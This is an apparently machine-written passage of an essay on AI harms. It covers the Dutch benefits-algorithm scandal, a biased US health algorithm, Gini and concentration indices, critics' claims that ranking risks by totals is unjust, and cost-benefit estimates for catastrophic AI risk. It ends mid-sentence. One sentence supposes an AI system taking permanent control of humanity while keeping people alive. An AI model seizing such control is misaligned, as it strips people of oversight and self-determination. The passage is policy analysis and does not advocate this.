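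The redress is still growing. *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (NL Times, 2024) reports that the state had taken over or cancelled €887 million of debts by February 2024, mostly those of victims. More than 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages by June 2026. A plan described in *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (NL Times, 2021) offered about 95,000 children between €2,000 and €10,000 each. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm one victim's children had suffered. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

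#### How much of it was the algorithm

The evidence supports a smaller role for an algorithm in the scandal than news reports often claim. The NL Times article on debts, for example, blames the whole scandal on one. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency ran a self-learning model that scored applications for childcare and rent benefits by their risk of error. Each month it sent the highest-scoring applications to staff, who made every decision about payment. The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were also recognised victims of the scandal.

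That is roughly an eighth of the parents recognised by the end of 2025. The true share may be higher, because the agency published the overlap in January 2024, when about half of the applicants were still waiting for a full assessment. The agency also passed risk scores to teams that investigated suspected abuse. But the harm began nine years before the model, and most of it seems to have come from harsh rules and the officials who applied them.

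The study also compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff treated the first group more harshly. Staff telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. One of the two comparison groups was unsuitable, and the agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors checked the work. More importantly, equal treatment after selection does little to help someone the model should not have selected. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases the model sent them.

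An earlier government analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, describes the people the model chose.

| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Average yearly income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |

The table shows who faced the extra checks, not who the victims were, because most of these people are not recognised victims. Those checked were disproportionately single parents, people on low incomes and foreigners. The analysis attributes this partly to people with low incomes getting the largest benefits and so risking the largest repayments. But the model also used Dutch nationality as an indicator in its own right, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny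 at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model also gave low incomes a higher risk score.

Removing nationality would not have been enough, because the model also used the time since an applicant's citizen service number was activated. The median was 2 years among the people it selected for childcare checks and 28 years among all recipients. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such a feature a proxy, meaning a seemingly neutral fact correlated with something like nationality or ethnicity.

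### A health-care algorithm in the United States

A learned prediction was much more directly responsible for harm in American hospitals than in Robodebt, where the error was in a fixed rule, or in the Dutch scandal, where people made the final decisions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Its designers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm ranked Black patients as needing less help.

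At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A better formula helps later patients, but the study did not establish how many earlier patients had died or become sicker after missing out on the extra help, so the loss per person cannot be compared with the losses from Robodebt.

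### Group rates and ratios

The simplest measure compares how often a harm happens to different groups. In the Dutch table, people without Dutch nationality were 4% of childcare benefit recipients and 21% of those selected, so *s* ÷ *g* is 5.25. For Dutch citizens it is 79 ÷ 96, or 0.82. Dividing 5.25 by 0.82 gives 6.4, so recipients without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be selected as Dutch recipients.

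Lawyers and equality bodies sometimes use an odds ratio instead. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives an example in which the odds ratio between women and men is 22, and interprets this to mean that women are 22 times more likely to be treated worse. That interpretation is roughly correct only when the outcome is rare. If a rule excludes 80% of women and 20% of men, women are four times as likely to be excluded, but the odds ratio is (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or 16.

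Neither ratio shows how big a harm is. Risks of 2 in a million and 1 in a million give the same ratio of rates as risks of 20% and 10%, so it helps to report the rates too.

### The worst-hit tenth, the Lorenz curve and the Gini index

Another approach is to measure the share of harm that falls on the worst-hit tenth of people, whatever group they belong to. Over a whole population, this share is often uninformative. About 1.5% of Australians repaid Robodebts, so the worst-hit tenth of the country bore 100% of the repayments, as it would for any harm that affects less than a tenth of the population.

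The measure is more informative about how losses were distributed among the victims. In Palmen's figures, 5,438 Dutch parents, about an eighth of the total, are in the bands above €60,000. Based on the limits of the bands, these parents received between 22% and 35% of the money. Their share of the losses was probably larger, because 26,532 parents are in the lowest band, where the €30,000 minimum applied to small and moderate losses alike.

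A Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution of losses. It orders people from the smallest loss to the largest and plots their cumulative share of the total. If five people lose $0, $0, $1,000, $2,000 and $7,000, the first two bear 0% of the total, the first three 10%, the first four 30%, and all five 100%. The curve joins these points. If everyone had lost $2,000, it would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the losses, the further the curve falls below that line.

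The Gini index is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It can also be written as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n² × x̄),

where n is the number of people, xᵢ is the loss of person i and x̄ is the average loss. In the example, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to $64,000, and 2 × 25 × $2,000 is $100,000, so the index is 0.64. Equal losses give 0. If one of the five people bore the entire loss, the index would be 0.8, the highest possible value for five people, and for very large populations the maximum approaches 1.

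For the three failures in the worked example, the result depends on whether one measures risks or deaths.

| Gini index | Concentrated | Spread | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of each person's risk (ex ante) | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Of deaths, if 100 people die (ex post) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | does not arise |
| Of deaths, if everyone dies (ex post) | does not realistically arise | does not realistically arise | 0 |

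The index depends only on the list of losses, not on who bears them, so 100 deaths give the same value whether all the dead come from one poor district or from all over the country. It is also the same whether the five people in the example lose thousands of dollars or a few cents.

Health economists solve part of this problem with a concentration index, which ranks people by income instead of by loss. If the poorest of the five people loses $7,000, the next poorest $2,000 and the middle one $1,000, the index is −0.64. If the richest person loses $7,000, the next richest $2,000 and the middle one $1,000, it is +0.64. The index is therefore better than the Gini index for judging whether a harm falls on people who were already badly off, at least when they are badly off because of low income.

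### The Gini study of 1,498 AI incidents

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies Gini indices to records of AI incidents, but not to measure inequality between people. It uses a June 2026 export from the MIT AI Incident Tracker that covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three severity ratings, from 0 to 5, for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. The three ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, which makes 44,940 ratings in all.

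Each kind of harm has a table with five rows, one for each positive severity rating from 1 to 5, and three columns, one for each pathway. Each cell gives the number of incidents with that rating on that pathway. A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to data with several columns. The matching Gini indices measure how unevenly the incidents are distributed over the five severity ratings, whereas an ordinary Gini index of harm measures how unevenly losses are distributed among people.

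Environmental harm scored highest on the main distance-based index, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure, property, physical harm and harm to democracy. Differential treatment scored 0.387 and civil rights 0.370. Malicious content scored lowest, at 0.359.

A high concentration index can reflect uniform ratings rather than severe harm. Under the formula, if every incident had the same rating on all three pathways, the index would be 0.462, whether that rating was 1 or 5. The index for environmental harm is almost exactly that. Giudici and colleagues also report a separate score that rises with severity, and environmental harm ranks last on it for all three pathways. These results suggest that nearly every incident got the same low rating for environmental harm, presumably because most incidents with chatbots, cars or fake videos have little to do with the environment. Malicious content ranks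 first for direct severity but last for concentration because its ratings vary more and include more high ones.

The paper states that a high index does not by itself mean that a harm is more severe, common or important, or that it affects more people. It still suggests that the index can help identify categories that may need more attention. The index seems a weak basis for setting priorities, because a regulator who followed it alone would start with the harm that most incidents barely involved. The low score for civil rights is also not evidence that such harms are spread evenly across the population, because the index does not record who suffered them.

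### What incident databases miss about victims

The tracker has a field for the people harmed, with entries such as "children" or "warehouse-workers", and fields for their number. But it rates severity for each incident rather than each group, so Giudici and colleagues could not use the harmed-party field in their scores. If a hiring tool slightly inconveniences most applicants and shuts out nearly all the disabled ones, the incident gets one set of ratings for both harms. A label like "children" also doesn't show whether the children were poor.

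Counting incidents also ignores how many people each one harms. A scheme that sends false debts to 433,000 people can take up one row, and so can a chatbot that insults one customer. The tracker's category for discrimination and toxicity contains 243 incidents, or 16% of the total, but its share of victims could be very different. Repeated harm to the same person is even harder to see. If a welfare system, a landlord's screening tool and a bank all wrongly reject the same woman, she may be one of the victims in three separate rows, with nothing to connect them.

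Databases that rely on public reports also miss harms that nobody has noticed. Robodebt's victims received a demand for money, but a patient whom the American algorithm ranked too low was told nothing and would have had no reason to complain about an algorithm. The Dutch model had been running for about five years when the benefits scandal became public in 2018.

Compensation registers contain much better information about individuals, because each person has to file a claim and someone has to examine it. They can also overcount, since a generous scheme can attract or accept people who were not harmed, as NRC alleges of the Dutch one. They exist only where a government or court has already accepted that there was something to compensate.

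## The argument that ranking by totals is unjust

Better records would show who suffers from AI systems, but a regulator could keep perfect records and still rank every risk by its total. Several critics of the AI industry think that would be unjust. Assembled from their writings, the argument runs:

1. AI systems already do serious harm to identifiable groups of people who were badly off to begin with.
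2. These people did not choose the risks and do not get a fair share of the benefits.
3. Justice gives their complaints a weight that a sum of harms leaves out.
4. Ranking risks by total expected harm moves money and attention away from them.
5. Therefore, ranking risks this way is unjust.

No critic defends all five steps. Some critics mainly object to predictions of human extinction, and only a few object to adding up harms as such.

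### Serious harm to people who were already badly off

Buolamwini (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, calls people "excoded" when an AI system shuts them out of something they need, as when a hospital's triage software leaves a patient without care or a screening tool keeps a tenant out of a flat. Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing racial and gender bias in commercial face analysis, argues that anyone can be excoded but marginalised people are at greater risk. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, add to these harms wrongful arrests, wage theft through management software, and hate speech in languages other than English.

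Robodebt and the American health-care algorithm are good evidence for this premise, but the premise doesn't cover everything that critics list as a present harm. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) puts algorithmic bias in the same category as invented facts, loss of privacy and the displacement of artists. One of its examples is an American lawyer whom a court fined $5,000 for filing a brief with fictitious cases from ChatGPT. This is a present harm, but the lawyer was probably not disadvantaged.

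### Choice and a fair share of the benefits

In testimony to Congress, Buolamwini argued that AI has spread so widely that individuals can hardly avoid it. Job applicants don't choose the software that reads their applications, and people who need government benefits can't apply to a different government.

The benefits are harder to generalise about, so whether a group gets a fair share of them has to be judged system by system. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that an American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generates none. Developers are therefore likely to build systems that work less well for Mozambicans. But the same paper describes halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI and that kill some drug-resistant bacteria. Drugs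 like these could help people in Mozambique as much as anyone, if they can get them.

Hardly anyone has agreed to the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, so lack of choice also doesn't distinguish present harms from future catastrophes. The objection applies to anyone who imposes a risk without asking, however large the harm is and whenever it occurs.

### How much extra weight?

In the worked example, moving the concentrated failure from a poor district to a rich one leaves the total at 100 expected deaths. Someone who accepts the argument thinks the poor district's deaths should count for more, or at least that the regulator should deal with them first.

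In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp favour a rights-based view, in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Jecker and colleagues refer to a strand of African philosophy in which belonging to a community gives each member the highest value. On this view, it may be wrong to sacrifice one member to help many.

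A utilitarian can accept part of this, since a careful sum would include the humiliation of a false accusation and the greater harm that losing a dollar does to a poor family. The disagreement is about whether any of the objection remains once those harms are counted.

If something does remain, its size matters. Suppose the regulator counts each death in the poor district as 1.005 deaths. The concentrated failure then scores 100.5 and ranks above the spread failure at 100, but it would rank below a spread failure with 101 expected deaths. At the other extreme, a regulator who gave the disadvantaged absolute priority would have to deal with one wrongly refused loan before a pandemic. None of these critics gives a number, and without at least a rough one, we can't tell from the argument which rankings are unjust.

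The people threatened by a catastrophe have complaints too. Jecker and colleagues reply that people who never exist because AI wiped out humanity are not wronged by never existing. At most, this argument removes the unborn from the comparison. Everyone at risk in the correlated failure is alive now, including the 1,000 residents of the poor district, although their risk from it is far smaller than in the concentrated case.

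Another possible reason to give a harm extra weight is that somebody caused it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on an influential critique of language models make this point in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The statement traces the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. A welfare agency whose software wrongly takes money from claimants should stop, however that harm compares with the risk of a pathogen. A charity that has harmed nobody doesn't have this reason to put the claimants first. The argument is therefore stronger against an agency that ranks its own wrongs by size than against a donor choosing between grants.

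### Three other complaints

Most of these authors also make complaints that someone could accept while still ranking risks by their totals.

Some critics argue that the probabilities are guesswork. Hanna and Bender describe a rogue AI that destroys humanity as a fantasy. Müller and Spielkamp object that estimates of the chance come from polls of experts, not observed frequencies. They add that even a 1% chance, multiplied by nearly endless future generations, outweighs any harm confined to the present. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, similarly contrasted "actual risks" with fearmongering. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' reasons for dismissing AI doom, and it lists the charge that doom is speculative separately from the charge that it draws attention away from more concrete harms.

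If catastrophe is extremely unlikely, present harms may well have the larger total, and ranking by totals would put them first without any appeal to justice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise argues that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. The complaint about distribution, by contrast, does not depend on disagreement about the numbers. In the worked example, everyone knows the probabilities, and one can still object to treating the three failures as equal.

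**The people giving the warnings have a conflict of interest.** Jecker and colleagues argue that AI companies profit from AI and so make poor guides to its ethics. Müller and Spielkamp think a company loses nothing by warning of extinction, because AI either stays under control and remains profitable or destroys everything. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies are drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

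A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a warning with people who don't have that conflict, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Warnings also have some downside for the people who make them, now that California and New York have laws on catastrophic risk.

**The wrong people are deciding.** Jecker and colleagues quote *Time* magazine's description of the typical effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources) as a university-educated white man in his twenties from North America or Europe. They argue that such people should not claim to speak for all humanity. Margaret Mitchell, another of Gebru's co-authors, made a similar complaint about the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter's priorities suited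 the supporters of the organisation behind it, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The complaint about who ranks the risks concerns procedure, and it is separate from the complaint that ranking by totals is unjust. A panel drawn from every country and income group might decide to add up harms, and a panel of rich young men might put discrimination first. But the complaints are related, because people who have never had a welfare benefit stopped may underestimate how much it hurts.

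Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres combine these themes. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, they trace the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence to Anglo-American eugenics. They think the old prejudices persist, and that developers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Jaiswal (2025), in another summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they also argue nobody can build a safe system whose uses are undefined.

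The claim about who gets hurt matters more to the ranking of risks than the history does. Someone could reject the account of eugenics and still find that face recognition leads police to arrest innocent Black men. A method of ranking also isn't wrong just because people with objectionable views once favored it.

### Institutions that keep exposing the same people

Some critics think the main injustice lies in the institutions behind the individual harms. Buolamwini uses the sociologist Johan Galtung's term "structural violence" for harm done by social arrangements that keep people from meeting their basic needs. She told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that AI can kill people slowly, through a lack of adequate health care, housing and economic opportunity.

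The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applies a similar idea to data. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, she sees statistical bias as a reflection of real, systematic differences in how people are treated, so she distrusts attempts to "fix" it as though there were one correct answer. A better formula reduced the American health-care algorithm's bias, for example, but didn't change the lower spending on Black patients that caused it. Another company could recreate the problem by training a new tool on the same spending records.

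Yearly measures of harm can miss whether the same people are harmed repeatedly. Suppose landlords' software in each of two cities wrongly rejects 100 tenants a year for ten years. In one city it rejects a different 100 people each year, so 1,000 people are rejected once. In the other it rejects the same 100 people ten times each. Both cities have the same total every year and, if their populations are equal, the same Gini index. Analysts would see the difference if they followed individuals over the decade.

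Buolamwini writes of generational scars, and a family that can't get a mortgage today may have less to leave its children. An analyst could include that loss by estimating expected harm over fifty years instead of only this year. To that extent, the structural complaint is about incomplete totals rather than about adding harms up.

Part of the objection to ranking by totals is about how losses come about. The same people could suffer the same losses over their lifetimes in two countries, through a long run of bad luck in one and because officials throw away complaints from a minority in the other. Any index calculated only from the losses must give both countries the same score, though most people would call only the second unjust.

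To tell the two apart, analysts need to know whether people can appeal an institution's decisions, whether anyone consulted them, and how long officials take to correct a known mistake like the one in Robodebt. Analysts could record these facts beside the total, or add "loss of standing" to the sum as another kind of harm with its own weight. Müller and Spielkamp would distrust the sum, because they think mathematical frameworks favour whatever is easiest to quantify. But an agency that can reform only one of two unjust institutions still has to compare them. AlgorithmWatch itself develops impact assessments for fundamental rights that compare risks systematically, state the limits of doing so and draw on a range of people's views.

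### Does concern about catastrophe displace concern about present harms?

The claim that resources move away from disadvantaged groups is the easiest part of the argument to test. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the feared result "deferred justice", in which equality waits until speculative risks have been dealt with. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the charge from the premises that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to aim legislation at future AI, and that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. It finds the charge largely unsupported. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, but the paper compares this to a climate summit that discusses global warming and leaves air pollution to others.

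#### The survey experiments

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

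One group in each experiment read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large those outcomes' impact would be.

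As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

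| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment fits the theory that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. The drop just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

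The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because reading five headlines once is very different from following two years of news coverage.

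Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that the risk of extinction does not hold the public's attention well. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that people worry more about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They found support for this when they tested messages on 1,063 people.

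#### What public concern can show about budgets

People can rate two risks 9 out of 10 each, but money an agency spends on one can't go to the other. Ratings of present harms could therefore stay high while the funding for them disappeared. Many of the people who control the money also don't answer to public opinion. A foundation's board can move $50 million without consulting voters, and a research director can reassign a team.

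The experiments do make one route to diversion less plausible. If extinction stories made voters stop caring about biased software, politicians would have less reason to regulate it, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the stories have this effect on voters. They did not measure what donors, officials or researchers do.

#### What researchers write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Words about injustice, racial disparity and the lack of any way to contest a decision appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, while words about catastrophe appeared almost exclusively in the safety papers. This split partly reflects how they chose the papers. The ethics set came from two conferences, one with "fairness" in its name, and much of the safety set came from safety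 laboratories.

They then had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mostly placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks were rare in both fields, but more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). The classification is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores. Agreement improved after they read its explanations and revised some of their own judgements.

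Roytburg and Miller found a similar split in collaborations. In their network of 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet they classed 51% of those researchers as "mixed" because their papers contained keywords from both fields. Neither study shows diversion, since two fields with little contact may compete for the same students and grants or may draw on different ones.

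#### Money and laws

Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that, according to a 2023 overview, the foundation Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research. Whether this money came at the expense of people harmed by today's AI depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, which also supports work on global poverty, so the alternative may have been malaria nets instead of audits of hiring software. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from problems like global poverty to preventing existential risk. This would divert resources from some of the worst-off people in the world, though not from the victims of AI.

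Spending on present harms has also grown. Ten American foundations made their $500 million pledge in 2025, two years after the public warnings of extinction. The warnings may still have diverted money from present harms, because the foundations might have pledged more without them.

The record on legislation is just as mixed. Most state AI laws and proposals in America deal with bias or deception rather than catastrophe. The EU delayed its rules on hiring and credit software, as critics would predict, but the delay had practical causes. A convincing test would follow the same donors and agencies over several years to see whether they cut work on present harms to pay for work on catastrophes.

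Even clear evidence of diversion by people worried about extinction would not show that ranking by totals caused it. In the earlier comparison of faulty hospital software with a future attack, ranking by total expected harm put the present harm first. This method consistently favours catastrophe only if analysts give catastrophe a high enough probability or count enormous numbers of future people. The critics could reasonably answer that a rule can be unjust even when it happens to protect the right people, because it would stop protecting them as soon as the numbers changed, but that objection no longer depends on diversion.

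### Measures that serve both aims

Many people reply that this is partly a false choice. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that taking doomsday seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risks. Buolamwini doesn't believe that superintelligent AI threatens humanity, but she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

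Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on auditing, explaining a model's decisions, protecting personal data and preventing misuse. A regulator that can inspect a model and block its release could act against a biased benefits system or a model that helps design pathogens. Reducing a present harm can also make catastrophe less likely. Jecker and colleagues note that misinformation about disease can raise the risk of a pandemic, and Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations might weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

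The overlap has limits. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may help with present harms but do nothing about existential ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found robustness, a system's ability to withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions, in about a fifth of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 that tried to connect the fields, although it would seem to matter to everyone.

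An agency that spends most of its budget on inspectors who check for both kinds of harm still has to decide how to spend the rest.

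## The utilitarian case for totals

An agency that cannot afford every protection has to leave some people exposed. Utilitarians think it should prevent as much harm as its budget allows, so they add up the harm each option would prevent and compare the totals. They base this method on the idea that no individual counts for more than another, although critics accuse them of ignoring individuals.

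### Why utilitarians add

If one fire kills three people, another kills one, and each death is equally bad, then the first fire is three times as bad. Anyone who ranks the second fire as worse has to hold that its victim mattered more than the other three combined.

Adding up expected harm also guarantees that more expected deaths rank as worse than fewer. Suppose a regulator can prevent either the concentrated failure, with 100 expected deaths, or a version of the spread failure with 101. If the regulator prevents the concentrated failure because its victims are poor, the choice results in one extra expected death. Over 1,000 such choices, an average of 1,000 more people would die. Any rule that departs from the total accepts more expected harm in some cases.

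Another defence of adding is that people would choose it if they did not know who they were. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the million people in the example would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in each failure. (In the concentrated case, that is a 1 in 1,000 chance of living in the district times a 1 in 10 chance of dying there.) To be as safe as possible, they would always prevent the failure with the largest total. This argument may not persuade someone who knows she lives in the district.

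The argument from repeated choices is weaker for rare catastrophes. If the correlated failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it would happen about once in 10,000 years, and no agency lasts long enough for the results to average out. So someone could accept adding up deaths and still doubt that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as 100 certain deaths. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) assumes separately that an outcome is as good as the total welfare in it and that a gamble is as good as the probability-weighted average of its outcomes.

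Critics can also accept that more deaths are worse, other things being equal, but deny that other things are equal when the victims were already badly off. Or they can reject adding small risks together, as the philosopher Emma Curran does in an argument discussed in the next section.

### Breaking the three-way tie

A utilitarian has no preference among the three failures as described, but deaths also have further effects. Suppose the loss of a whole population would disrupt food and medicine supplies so badly that another 500,000 people died elsewhere. That adds 50 expected deaths (0.0001 × 500,000), so the correlated failure ranks first with 150. If the deaths in the poor district instead forced its only clinic to close, and 60 more residents died as a result, the concentrated failure would rank first with 160. The spread failure would probably rank last, since a town that loses one person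 in 10,000 can usually keep its schools and hospitals running.

Counting future people doesn't always break the tie. If each person who dies would have had two descendants over the next century, the expected loss from every failure is 200 descendants. The correlated failure becomes worse only if survivors of the smaller disasters would have more children to make up for the deaths, or if the million people are all that is left of humanity. In the second case, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 trillion future lives is an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

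### Counting only people alive today

The simplest argument for putting catastrophic AI risk first counts only people alive today. There are about 8.2 billion of them, so one percentage point of extinction risk comes to 82 million expected deaths. Whether AI risk should rank first on that basis depends on how likely extinction is, how much anyone can reduce that likelihood, and at what cost.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers gives a median estimate from 2023 of 5% for human extinction or something similar, and 10% on one version of the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters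 with strong track records, gave 0.12%. Multiplied by the number of people now alive, the two groups' estimates come to about 1.6 billion and 10 million expected deaths.

Both numbers overstate the deaths among present people. Many of today's adults will have died of other causes well before 2100. An existential catastrophe also needn't kill everyone, because an AI system might take permanent control and keep humans alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares this to the way humans conserve giant pandas.

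#### Does it pass a government's test?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid the first problem by looking only ten years ahead. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, and the chance in a decade is about 1.85%. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

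They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing.

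The weakest number is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They find this plausible and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. On their most cautious assumptions, the package pays for itself only if the true cut is at least about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the cost, and that part would pay for itself with a cut of about 0.0016 points, or 1 in 65,000.

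#### Does it beat bednets?

Passing a cost-benefit test is easier than coming first in a utilitarian ranking. If the package cut the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000. Even if the package cut the chance by 0.5 points, it would cost $16,000 a life, four times as much as bednets.

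Spending on AI safety alone might do better. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least 1% in relative terms. The table applies that estimate to different probabilities of catastrophe and assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Present lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
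|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the cautious figure used by Greaves and MacAskill) | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.12% (sceptical forecasters) | 98,000 | $10,200 |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 4.1 million | $240 |
| 20% (worried experts) | 16.4 million | $60 |

Above a break-even probability of about 0.3%, spending on AI safety does more for people alive today than spending on bednets. If the 1% estimate is ten times too high, the break-even point rises to 3%, still below the median researcher's answer. The next billion dollars may well achieve less than it would have when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. In 2021 the only major foundation that treated AI risk as a key area spent under $30 million a year on it, but a single donor now plans to give $100 million.

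#### How much of national income?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out what a purely selfish society should pay. In a rough version of the model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:
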